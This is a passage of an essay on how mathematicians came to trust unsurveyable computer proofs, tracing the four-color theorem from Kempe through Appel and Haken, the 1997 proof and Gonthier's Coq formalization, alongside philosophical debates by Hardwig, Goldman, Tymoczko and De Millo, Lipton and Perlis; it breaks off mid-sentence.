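# How expert communities came to trust results they could not check by hand

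## What does it mean to trust a result that nobody can check by hand?

A mathematical proof is an argument that other people can read and verify. For centuries, mathematicians started to use a new result once colleagues had read its proof and found nothing wrong. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. They used a computer to work through more cases than any person could read. Many computer proofs have followed, some of them far longer. One from 2016, which settled a question about coloring the whole numbers, takes up 200 terabytes. Players of backgammon, chess and Go faced a similar problem when programs began to recommend moves that the strongest human players could not justify. The players had to decide whether to believe the programs.

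Proofs that nobody can check by hand lack what is usually called surveyability, a term that comes from the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko. A proof is surveyable if a human mathematician can read through it and verify it step by step.

### Four questions in one word

People who ask whether an unsurveyable proof deserves their trust may be asking any of four things:

1. Is the claim true?
2. Is the reasoning valid, so that the conclusion really follows?
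3. Is the claim on the page the one that its authors intended?
4. Does anyone understand why it holds?

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, an English barrister and mathematician, published an invalid proof of the four-color theorem, although the theorem is true. For the third question, suppose a mathematician tries to write down the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2, but forgets the condition on p + 2. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes then validly proves the written statement but leaves the conjecture unproved. As for the fourth, someone who watches a computer check every case of a problem may become certain of the answer without understanding why no case failed.

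### Proofs, proof assistants and engines

Ideally, a proof is a series of steps, each of which follows from the ones before. But Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, describes published proofs as arguments addressed to other mathematicians, who expect the writer to skip routine steps. A proof that included every step would be too long for anyone to take in. Authors and readers differ over what counts as routine, though, and a skipped step can contain a serious error.

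A formal proof spells out every step in a logical language so that a program can check each one, but that much detail makes the proof mostly unreadable to people.

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks each inference. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013; others are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. A pass from Lean helps answer the first two questions but leaves the other two open. It also does not show whether a result is worth having. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but interests nobody.

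An engine is a program that plays a board game and evaluates positions and moves. Many engines look ahead through possible moves and replies, score the resulting positions, and recommend the move that leads to the best score. The output is a move and a number, with no argument, so a player has little reasoning to inspect. The player can ask whether the move is good and whether anyone can explain it.

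### Finding an answer and checking it

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Someone who tries to factor 28,278,749 by testing the primes in order will fail 499 times before reaching 3,571, which divides it. Once the answer, 3,571 × 7,919, is known, one multiplication confirms it. The gap widens as the numbers grow. Adding a digit to each factor means seven or eight times as many attempts in the search, but only a few more lines in the multiplication. Faster methods of factoring exist, but for large numbers they are still much slower than multiplying.

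A person can check a pair of factors by multiplying them, without knowing where they came from. Even if they came from a lucky guess or a program full of bugs, the multiplication shows whether they are correct. Computer scientists call a record like this pair of factors a certificate, which a program produces along with its answer and a simpler program can use to confirm that answer. Such checks are the main reason to hope that people can rely on a source they do not understand.

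Ordinary proofs are much harder to check. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Greiffenhagen cites, thought that finding a mistake in an informal proof can take as much insight and luck as finding the proof did. Two referees spent a summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailing Wiles daily about points they could not follow. People who assess proofs by AI systems now face the same burden. Expert graders for First Proof, a project that tests such systems on research problems, gathered at Harvard in 2026 for two days of intensive reviewing. Scientific American reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who conceived the project, told an audience that one of its main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions," according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

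A formal proof makes a mathematical result easier to check, however long the argument took to find, because a program only has to confirm one small step at a time. But somebody still has to produce the formal version, and for most of the history of mathematics nobody could.

### How good was checking by hand?

Checking proofs by hand is less reliable than the reputation of mathematics would suggest. Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890, even though the problem was famous and had plenty of interested readers. Kempe's case was not rare. Greiffenhagen mentions a 1935 catalog in which Maurice Lecat identified 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians.

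A more recent example is a theorem that Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published with Mikhail Kapranov in 1991. It concerned ∞-groupoids, which are algebraic structures for describing shapes in many dimensions. Carlos Simpson showed that the theorem is false. In *Publications*, the list of papers on his web page, Voevodsky attached a warning to the entry, saying that the error probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4. Even after he knew that the theorem was wrong, he hedged about which step had failed. According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, confirmation came a quarter of a century after the mistake. Voevodsky and Kapranov had proved their assertion in all the difficult cases, but it failed in the simple one, and Voevodsky said, "We never bothered to check."

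It was the second error to come to light in Voevodsky's published work. The first was smaller, but it was in a paper that other mathematicians had widely read and repeatedly applied. He fixed it by reaching the result another way. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*, he described a mathematician's work as 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, and thought that the more original an insight was, the more verification it would later need. He went on to develop new foundations for mathematics that would let computers do part of that verification.

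Mathematicians can disagree about easy material as well as the hard mathematics in both examples. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether one purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when given a reason that other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it.

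That last finding suggests that those who accepted the proof understood the objection and thought it did not matter, since hearing about a slip they had overlooked should have changed their minds. If so, the dispute was over how much a proof has to spell out.

Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians today have no single standard of validity. One calculus argument is limited evidence for that claim, and Giaquinto (2016), in a seminar talk titled *Mathematical proof*, disputed that the data support it. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians agreed strongly about typical proofs with standard methods but split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they regarded as atypical. So the disagreement may mostly affect unusual kinds of proof,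 including computer proofs.

Before a journal publishes a result, an expert referee normally reviews the paper. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and received 13 replies. Six editors thought that a referee should check all proofs in detail, and five thought that checking some was enough. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. These are impressions from a tiny sample. Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agree, on a scale where 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The result for mathematics was more encouraging: one conference scored 0.78, while four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science averaged 0.13. However, these scores measure agreement about whether to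 accept a paper, which is different from whether its proofs are right.

### Taking other experts' word for it

Mathematicians often use theorems whose proofs they have not read. Geist and colleagues quote the mathematician Thomas Hales on a 1,728-page preprint of a proof by Frederick Almgren. Hales wondered how to become confident enough to cite the proof, and said he would feel very fortunate to work through it in a year. The Simons Foundation describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust.

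The philosopher John Hardwig thought that experts in every field trust results they cannot check themselves. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) considers a person, B, who has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe a claim, p. B may have done none of the research, may be unable to do it, and may not even understand A's evidence. Hardwig argued that B's belief in p is still rational. Otherwise, a very large share of what people believe in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

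Hardwig argued that when B believes p on A's word, B's reasons are evidence that A knows what A is talking about, not evidence for p. The case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before, and a chain of people who rely on one another has to end with somebody who holds the evidence.

Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team went through over two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind it wanted. Collecting the data took about 50 physicists perhaps 50 person-years, and one regional group then spent about 60 more analyzing a third of it. Hardwig remarks that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. He described the general pattern using four people, A, B, C and D. A knows m, and B knows n. C knows that A knows m, and that m implies o. D knows that B knows n and that C knows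 o, and also that n and o together imply p. The question is whether D, who has checked neither n nor o, knows p. Hardwig gave two possible answers and left the choice to the reader. Either people can know things "vicariously", without holding the evidence, or the community knows p and no single person in it does.

The main reply came from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Hardwig's second article on the subject, from 1991, had described trust in experts as "at least partially blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, answered that it need not be blind, because novices can collect evidence about experts even when the experts' own evidence is beyond them. He listed five kinds: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether further experts agree, ratings and credentials from third parties, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic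 Independence*, argued that if testimony never supplied evidence, the experts in Hardwig's own chains would be short of evidence too, since they get so much of what they know from each other. This objection seems right, but it does not weaken the rest of Hardwig's case, because people still depend on experts they cannot check, with better or worse grounds for doing so.

Hardwig had already anticipated one item on Goldman's list. Asking a second expert about the first, he wrote, only extends one's reliance on experts. So how much is a second opinion worth? Goldman worked this out with probabilities. Suppose expert X asserts a hypothesis H. The strength of that evidence is a ratio:

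P(X asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, if H is false)

With made-up figures of 0.9 and 0.3 the ratio is 3, which takes a listener from even odds to 75% confidence. Now expert Y agrees. The first ratio has to be multiplied by a second:

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

If Y looked into the matter separately and is as accurate as X, Y's agreement contributes 0.9 over 0.3 again. The total rises to 9, and the listener's confidence rises to 90%. If Y repeats whatever X asserts, Y's agreement contributes 1 over 1, and the total stays at 3. Someone who goes along with X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right, contributes 0.8 over 0.8, which is also 1, so the total stays at 3 however many such supporters X has.

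The value of a second check depends on whether the second checker would have caught the first one's mistake. Goldman warned that people in the same field often share influences, so we cannot assume they are independent. Two computer programs, or two AI systems with similar training, may also tend to go wrong on the same cases.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source of evidence. Very few people can work out in advance, for example, that a solar eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A forecaster who keeps getting such things right must know something, even if nobody else understands the method. Games provide plenty of this kind of evidence, because anyone who knows the rules can see who won. Pure mathematics provides much less, because no public event reveals that a theorem is false. Voevodsky's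 false theorem was in print, where any specialist could test the simple case.

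## How did mathematicians come to accept the four-color theorem?

A single map that needed five colors would have refuted the four-color conjecture, and people looked for one. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, mentions E. F. Moore of the University of Wisconsin, who in the 1960s built maps that no known method of proof could handle, hoping that one of them would need a fifth color. By 1968 Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple had proved that four colors are enough for any map with up to 40 countries, but larger maps remained an open question. Their argument had so many special cases that they left the details in a library at Yale instead of publishing them.

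### A smallest map that needs five colors

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. They supposed that some maps need five colors and considered one with as few countries as possible, called a minimal counterexample. Four colors are then enough for every map with fewer countries. They had to show that no minimal counterexample can exist. They only had to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point, because the general case follows from that one.

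Suppose the minimal counterexample contained a country with only three neighbors. We could remove that country, color the smaller map with four colors, and put the country back. Its neighbors use at most three colors, so one is free for it. The whole map would then have a four-coloring, which is impossible for a counterexample, so the minimal counterexample has no such country.

A configuration is a particular arrangement of neighboring countries. It is reducible if any four-coloring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, perhaps after swapping some colors elsewhere. A minimal counterexample cannot contain a reducible configuration. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem, because a minimal counterexample would have to contain one of them,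 which is impossible.

Kempe's failed proof already had this form. His unavoidable set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five borders, and he wrongly thought that a country with five borders, a pentagon, is reducible. Later mathematicians had to replace the pentagon with larger configurations.

### Why some configuration must appear

The proof that a set is unavoidable starts from a formula of Leonhard Euler's. If a map has C countries (counting the sea around it as one), M meeting points and B borders, then

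C + M = B + 2

Now give each country with k borders a charge of 6 − k. A pentagon gets 1, a hexagon gets 0, a heptagon gets −1, and so on. Each border belongs to two countries, so the charges on the whole map add up to 6C − 2B. Each border also has two ends, and three borders meet at each meeting point, so 3M = 2B. Putting M = 2B/3 into Euler's formula gives C = B/3 + 2, and therefore

6C − 2B = (2B + 12) − 2B = 12

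The charges add up to 12 on every map. Since this total is positive, some country must have a positive charge, which means it has five borders or fewer, so Kempe's set is unavoidable.

Mathematicians can learn more from the formula by moving the charge around. Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who worked on the problem for some forty years, invented this method, and Haken named it discharging. Wilson illustrates it with a result that Paul Wernicke found in 1904: a map with no country of two, three or four borders must contain either two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Suppose such a map contains neither. Then all five neighbors of every pentagon have at least seven borders, and so have negative charge. Let a fifth of a unit of charge move from each pentagon to each of its neighbors. The pentagons end at zero, and the hexagons stay at zero. A heptagon starts at −1,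 so it would need charge from at least six pentagons to become positive. But it has only seven neighbors, and if six of them were pentagons, two of those would touch, which we have ruled out. Larger countries start further below zero and stay negative for the same reason. No country ends up with a positive charge, but moving charge around cannot change the total of 12, so no such map exists.

Wernicke's configurations were not known to be reducible, so his result did not prove the theorem. Larger sets of configurations need more complicated rules for moving charge, with more cases to examine.

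### Why the proof needed a computer

In 1913 the American mathematician G. D. Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. A ring of six countries surrounds the diamond, and there are 31 essentially different ways to color that ring. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond directly, and the other fifteen do so after some color swaps elsewhere in the map. A person can check this in about an afternoon, but the number of colorings roughly triples with each country added to the ring, reaching 199,291 for a ring of 14.

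Haken first heard about the approach as a student in Kiel, at a lecture by Heesch in 1948. Heesch thought there might be ten thousand configurations to examine and had examined five hundred, at about one a day. At that rate the rest would have taken 26 years. By 1965 Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher who worked with Heesch, was running the tests on a computer.

An unchecked case could easily mislead people, as happened in 1971. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found that the theorem would follow if one configuration was reducible in the way that Birkhoff's diamond is. The configuration was on Heesch's list of those with this property, but Shimamoto asked for a fresh check. While rumors of a proof spread, a 26-hour computer run showed that the configuration did not have the property.

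### What Appel and Haken did by hand

Appel, an experienced programmer, began working with Haken at the University of Illinois in late 1972. At first the computer handled the discharging as well. Every two weeks or so they changed the method or the program and ran it again. Late in 1975 they noticed that charge kept getting stuck behind rows of hexagons, and Haken proposed letting it jump over them. That would have meant rewriting the program from scratch, so they chose to do the final version of the discharging by hand, which also let them make small changes whenever they wanted.

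In the finished proof, people did the discharging by hand, using 487 rules for moving charge and going through about 10,000 neighborhoods of countries with positive charge. The computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility, which took about 1,200 hours of machine time. If a configuration took too long to test, Appel and Haken dropped it and looked for replacements. They estimated that a person would need about five years of 40-hour weeks to check the output for one of the harder configurations.

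Appel and Haken finished their proof in late June 1976, and Appel wrote on the department's blackboard, "Modulo careful checking it appears that four colors suffice." They had to check it quickly because Appel was leaving for France in late July and they suspected that rivals were close to a proof. Their children helped, and Laurel Appel went through 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days.

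Haken found it reassuring that if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, others could take its place, so one bad case could not bring down the proof. He spoke of the proof's "incredible stability." The computer scientist Richard Lipton, who met Haken when he came to give a talk, recalls in *the four color theorem* (2009) that Haken treated the problem much like an engineering project. Haken's argument is a good reason to believe the theorem, but it is weaker support for the proof as written, since a proof with a bad case has to be repaired before it proves the theorem.

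The size of the unavoidable set depends on the version. According to Wilson, the preprint of July 1976 listed 1,936 configurations. Some appeared twice and others contained smaller ones on the list, so the published version of December 1977 had 1,482, which Appel and Haken later cut to 1,405. Other accounts give slightly different totals without identifying the list. Bailey and Borwein write in *The colorful life of the four-color theorem* that the 1,936 later became 1,476. The graph theorist Robin Thomas put the number at 1,478 in a 1996 paper with three colleagues, and at 1,476 two years later. These differences do not affect the theorem, because the proof still holds if the set includes extra reducible configurations.

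### Polite applause

Haken presented the proof in August 1976 to a crowded lecture hall at the University of Toronto. Donald Albers, who reported on the meeting, expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. Ted Swart, a mathematician who had also been working on the problem, remembered a slightly warmer response. Albers found that one mathematician after another was uneasy about the computer's role. They worried that the hundreds of pages of printout might contain an error, and they hoped for a much shorter proof.

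Some of the objections had little to do with errors. Bailey and Borwein recall people complaining that the proof amounted to "the computer says," and asking how that differed from believing something because the mathematician John von Neumann says it. One head of department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He reasoned that since nobody could now be the first to solve the problem, no first-rate mathematician would work on it, and a decent proof might never come. The mathematics writer Ian Stewart complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem is true and made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence." Philosophers soon began to ask whether such an argument counts as a proof at all.

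The specialists were more welcoming. William Tutte, a leading graph theorist, had written two years earlier that people who used this approach were real optimists, but when he received the preprint, he praised the result in verse, comparing it to the slaying of a sea monster. Wilson writes that Haken's lectures in the United States and Appel's in Europe convinced their audiences.

The refereeing was unusually thorough for the time. Appel and Haken submitted the paper to the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* partly because they wanted to suggest referees. Frank Allaire checked the reducibility part. He had better methods than Appel and Haken and had expected to finish his own proof within months, so few people were as well equipped to find a fault. Jean Mayer checked the discharging part, and Appel spent much of his stay in France going through it with him step by step. This let Mayer ask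 about anything he did not follow, but it also made him less independent than a referee who reads a proof alone.

### Where the errors were

By the early 1980s there were rumors of a serious mistake. They probably started with Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student who was checking the discharging for a master's thesis. Schmidt found an error that took Haken two weeks to correct. One configuration was also drawn incorrectly. Apart from these and a few misprints, according to Wilson, nobody has found a significant error in the proof.

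The error Schmidt found was in the part of the proof done by hand, not in the computer work that had worried the critics in Toronto. Both the authors and the referee had missed it. Thomas (1998) reports in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that Schmidt verified about 40% of the discharging paper in the year allowed for the thesis, and that this was the most comprehensive check of the proof Thomas knew of. If errors of that size were spread evenly, we would expect one or two more in the other 60%. One error is very little to extrapolate from, but it was a reason to read the rest.

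In 1986 the editor of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* invited Appel and Haken to respond to the rumors. They explained that people had misunderstood Schmidt's results. They also wrote that the original proof had 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 further diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche, besides the computer work. They admitted that "few mathematicians have read them in any detail." In 1989 they published a book, *Every Planar Map is Four Colorable*, which corrected the known errors and printed the microfiche pages. Celebratio Mathematica gives its length as 741 pages.

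The book made the proof easier to obtain, but checking it was still very hard. As late as 2009, Steinberger wrote in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* that apparently nobody had ever fully and independently checked the discharging.

### A proof that anyone could rerun

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to convince themselves that the theorem was true, "mainly for our own peace of mind." They also had a practical interest in it, because Robertson, Seymour and Thomas had been working on Hadwiger's conjecture, a broader claim about coloring networks, and their proof of one case depends on the four-color theorem.

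Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) began by reading Appel and Haken's proof but gave up after about a week, as they explain in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*. To check reducibility, they would have had to write a good deal of software and type in descriptions of 1,478 configurations by hand, and this was not even the most controversial part. They thought the use of a computer might be "a necessary evil," but the hand-checked part disturbed them more because it was extraordinarily complicated and, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. They decided it would be easier, and more fun, to find their own proof by the same general approach. This took a year, and the full version appeared in 1997.

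Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas used an unavoidable set of 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, compared with Appel and Haken's 487 rules. They multiplied all the charges by ten, so a country with d neighbors starts with 10(6 − d) and the total is 120. The rules move charge between countries without changing the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. They had to show that one of the 633 configurations always lies within two steps of that country.

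Very large countries need only a short argument. If none of the configurations is nearby, each neighbor passes on at most 5 units, so a country with d neighbors ends with a charge of at most 10(6 − d) + 5d = 60 − 5d. This is zero or less when d is at least 12, so a country that large can end with a positive charge only if one of the configurations is nearby. Countries with six neighbors or fewer could also be handled by hand. The five cases from 7 to 11 neighbors were much harder, and their proofs ran to about 13,000 lines.

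Robertson and his colleagues wrote 13,000 lines of their proof in a formal language that a program could read. A person can check any one of these lines, but hardly all of them. Robertson's group responded to doubts about a computer proof by having the computer do more of the work, which makes sense because the part that most needed checking was the one Appel and Haken had done by hand.

Anyone could download the programs, data and documentation from a public server at Georgia Tech and rerun the proof. On a workstation of the time, checking reducibility took about three hours and checking the discharging about 20 minutes. Others wrote their own programs to check the computer work. According to Thomas, two of his students each verified one part, and a student of the mathematician Bojan Mohar verified both.

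Robertson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved that the hardware or the compiler, which turns program text into machine instructions, worked correctly. They considered it vastly more likely that a person would make a mistake while checking so many cases than that different machines and compilers would all make the same error. They also conceded that checking a program is much harder than checking a mathematical proof of the same length.

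Steinberger later reused the programs from 1997 to check his own proof, which has 2,822 configurations, all of the simplest reducible type, and 42 rules. He only had to replace the data files and make small changes to the programs. But his result does less to confirm the 1997 proof than a second proof normally would, because a bug in those programs could affect both.

### Gonthier's formal proof

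Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, argued in *Formal Proof* (2008) that running a program several times on the same input is weak evidence, because the most common cause of "computer" error is a programmer's mistake, which the program repeats on every run.

In 2000 Georges Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq to prove that part of the 1997 code was correct. But he could have misstated what the code was supposed to do, and he believed the only way to settle that was to formalize the whole theorem. He finished in 2005. The proof is about 60,000 lines long.

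Coq could not have handled a written-out derivation of every case. A single configuration with a ring of 14 involves about 20 million cases, and 137 of the 633 configurations are that large. Gonthier instead wrote a program, inside Coq, that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved that any configuration that passes the test is reducible. Coq then only had to run the program on each of the 633. In Coq's logic, a calculation can count as a proof, much as we check that 2 + 2 = 4 by adding. The reducibility part took a few months of part-time work. The underlying theory of maps took a few years, since he could not rely on pictures or on facts that specialists take for granted.

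With the formal proof, readers no longer had to trust the written mathematical argument, including steps that the 1997 paper had only sketched or left to them. They also didn't have to trust the programmers, because the formal proof covers the code that tests the configurations.

Readers still had to trust Coq itself, the machine it ran on, and the statement of the theorem. Gonthier took particular care over the statement. He had first proved a version about abstract structures called hypermaps, whose definitions are so technical that a skeptic would have had to work through some 5,000 lines to understand the statement. He therefore added a proof of the theorem about ordinary maps in the plane. To understand that version, a reader needs about 40 lines of elementary topology and about 100 lines on the properties of the real numbers. Under these definitions, for instance, two regions are adjacent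 if they share a boundary point that is not a corner, and a corner is a point where at least three regions meet. A mathematician can read this in an afternoon and decide whether it describes the familiar problem. Gonthier pointed out that people can test Coq in practice because it also checks many other proofs.

### Which step changed minds?

It is hard to say which step changed mathematicians' minds, because nobody seems to have polled them before and after each one. Most of the evidence comes from people who took part. The 1989 book did not convince everyone. Robertson and colleagues wrote in 1996 that the original proof "has not been fully accepted," and Thomas still reported some skepticism two years later. But they were presenting a replacement proof, which gave them a reason to emphasize the doubts. Tutte and other specialists had believed the result from the start.

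In Wilson's account, the formal proof finally allowed doubters to consider the problem solved. But Gonthier guessed that the controversy had perhaps died down before he began, with the book and the work of Robertson's team, and he says he took on the project mainly to explore what a modern proof system could do. Bailey and Borwein report a remark by the mathematician Chandler Davis that the careful use of computers settled the worries of the 1970s 25 years later. That date falls between the 1997 proof and Gonthier's, so Davis could have meant either.

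The 1997 proof seems the most likely turning point for people who doubted that the argument was valid. Graph theorists had complained that nobody had checked the discharging. The new proof dealt with that complaint, and several people then confirmed it with their own programs. Gonthier's proof gave much stronger assurance, but most mathematicians had probably made up their minds by then.

Recent work in graph theory supports the same conclusion. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) give a new proof that also yields a much faster method for coloring maps. It uses more than 8,200 configurations, and the computer checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. They do not offer a formal proof, which would require a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++, the language they needed for speed.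 The computation is also much larger than Gonthier's. They published their code so that skeptical readers can run it, and they wrote the rest of the argument for people to verify. Robertson's team asked much the same of readers in the 1990s, and Mohar, a coauthor of the new paper, had a student who checked that earlier proof.

According to Inoue and colleagues, every correct proof of the theorem still relies on a computer to check cases that people could not check reliably. Stewart's complaint has outlasted the doubts about errors. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* called the theorem one of the most famous problems that mathematicians keep returning to after solving them, either because the argument is too convoluted or because it does not explain why the result is true.

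## What did the critics of computer proofs object to?

Many early critics of the four-color proof worried that it contained a mistake, but others would have objected even if it were flawless. In 1979 Tymoczko argued that the computer had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. The same year, three computer scientists argued that nobody could come to believe a formal proof too long and dull to read. In 1994 the geometer William Thurston wrote that mathematicians had mainly wanted to understand why the theorem is true. Versions of all these arguments came back in 2026, when AI companies began to release machine-written proofs by the hundred.

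### Did the computer turn mathematics into an experiment?

Philosophers have traditionally regarded mathematical knowledge as a priori, which means that it rests on reasoning alone and not on observation. Tymoczko thought that the four-color theorem was the first exception. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A traditional proof convinces people, and mathematicians can survey it and write it out formally.
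2. Appel and Haken's proof convinces people, and someone could write it out formally, but nobody can survey it, because checking the computer's part would take more than a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians fill this gap by relying on the computer, and their confidence in computers comes from experience.
4. So people know the theorem partly by experiment, and anyone who accepts the proof has changed the meaning of "proof."

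Tymoczko agreed that mathematicians know the four-color theorem, but he thought they would have to give up the beliefs that mathematics relies only on proofs and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science. He also imagined a supercomputer producing a proof that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself, one too complex for any mathematician to follow. He asked whether we would believe the result or decide that the evidence for the machine's reliability was too weak.

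The philosopher Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. In Teller's view, a good mathematician's argument does not become a new kind of proof because a reader cannot follow it. Likewise, a computer that uses our methods of proof produces proofs of the old kind, and the only question is whether it made a mistake. The mathematician Ted Swart compared the four-color proof with other proofs by exhaustion, which reduce a theorem to a list of cases, show that the list is complete, and test every case. These lists range from ones short enough to test in one's head to ones so long that they need a computer.

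Two other critics, Detlefsen and Luker, accepted that a computer calculation is partly empirical, but said that a calculation by hand is too. The mistakes that Laurel Appel caught in the hand-worked part of the four-color proof support this view.

Part of the disagreement came from the word "survey." Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes used it to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. They suggest using Bassler's 2006 distinction, in which a proof is locally surveyable if a reader can check each step and globally surveyable if a reader can see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof seems to fail only the local test, since a reader can see in a few minutes why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem.

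The philosopher Tyler Burge gave a more ambitious reply in 1998. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) explains it by comparing computers with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof may remember having already proved a lemma. She uses it without first testing her memory or adding a premise about her memory to the proof. Burge thought she was entitled to do this unless she had reason to distrust her memory. Appel and Haken understood what their program was doing at every stage, and it followed the same steps they would have, only faster. In Burge's view they could rely on it in the same way, so their knowledge was a priori. They would have lost their justification if they had learned that the machine was faulty, but they did not need to prove beforehand that it was working.

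This reply only covers programs that people understand. Burge contrasted them with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good track record would be a reason to believe the genius, but that reason would be based on experience. Duede and Davey think neural networks are like the genius. They imagine one that sorts graphs (points joined by lines) by whether four colors are enough to color them. Even if it has never been wrong in tests, nobody knows what procedure it follows, so nobody can say it is carrying out their reasoning for them. Duede and Davey propose attaching a proof checker that people do understand. They argue that people can then know the result a priori, even if they cannot read the proof or tell how the network found it.

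Burge's reply may be weaker than it looks, though. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he later changed his mind about a related claim, that people can have purely a priori grounds for believing what someone tells them. He came to see such beliefs as always slightly empirical, because the listener has to perceive the words. People have to perceive a printout too, so the concession seems to apply to computer proofs, but it applies equally to any theorem a mathematician learns from a journal.

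Formal proof has made Tymoczko's objection less pressing without refuting it. Readers of Gonthier's proof have to take much less on trust than readers of Appel and Haken's, but they still rely on a physical machine. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know theorems proved by computer only from experience. He added that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's, which seems right. Tymoczko's argument is much stronger on whether this knowledge is a priori than on how certain it is.

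### Can people believe a proof that nobody reads?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by discussing and using it, not through formal logic. They were responding to some computer scientists' hope of proving formally that programs meet their specifications, as mathematicians prove theorems. A mathematician with a new proof first tells friends. If they find it believable, a draft circulates, and then referees read it. Later readers put the proof in their own words, use the theorem, generalize it, and connect it with other fields. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing in 1964, hardly anyone understood his proof. Others then reinterpreted the technique in algebraic terms and found new uses for it, and by 1979 graduate students in set theory routinely learned it.

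De Millo and colleagues thought a formal verification could never go through this process. The verification of a 300-line program might run to 20,000 lines, and nobody would sketch it on a napkin or borrow an idea from it. In their view, people could only believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith," or reject it.

One of the critics' own examples supports formal checking. An American group and a Japanese group had announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's, though both badly wanted to. A third group then obtained the American result, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. At least one of the two proofs must have contained an error that expert readers had missed. Formal checking is designed to catch such errors, and at least one group would have been unable to complete a formal check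 of its proof.

The journal printed eleven letters in response under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Most were enthusiastic, and one manager thanked the authors for explaining why he need not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Only Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer, both computer scientists, defended verification. Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that its correctness is not a matter for "a general election." Maurer compared verifiers with compilers, which programmers had come to trust even though nobody reads the machine code they produce.

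De Millo and colleagues had joked that anyone who ran into the hall with a verification would become a social pariah. Maurer replied with a story. A colleague was trying to prove that a short sorting program always stops. The program walks along a list of 100 numbers, swaps two neighbors if they are in the wrong order, and steps back after each swap, except at the start of the list, where it moves on. To prove that it stops, one needs a whole number that never goes below zero and gets smaller at every step. Maurer was a mile down the highway when he saw what to use, and he rushed back to tell his colleague. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and let I be the current position. The quantity is

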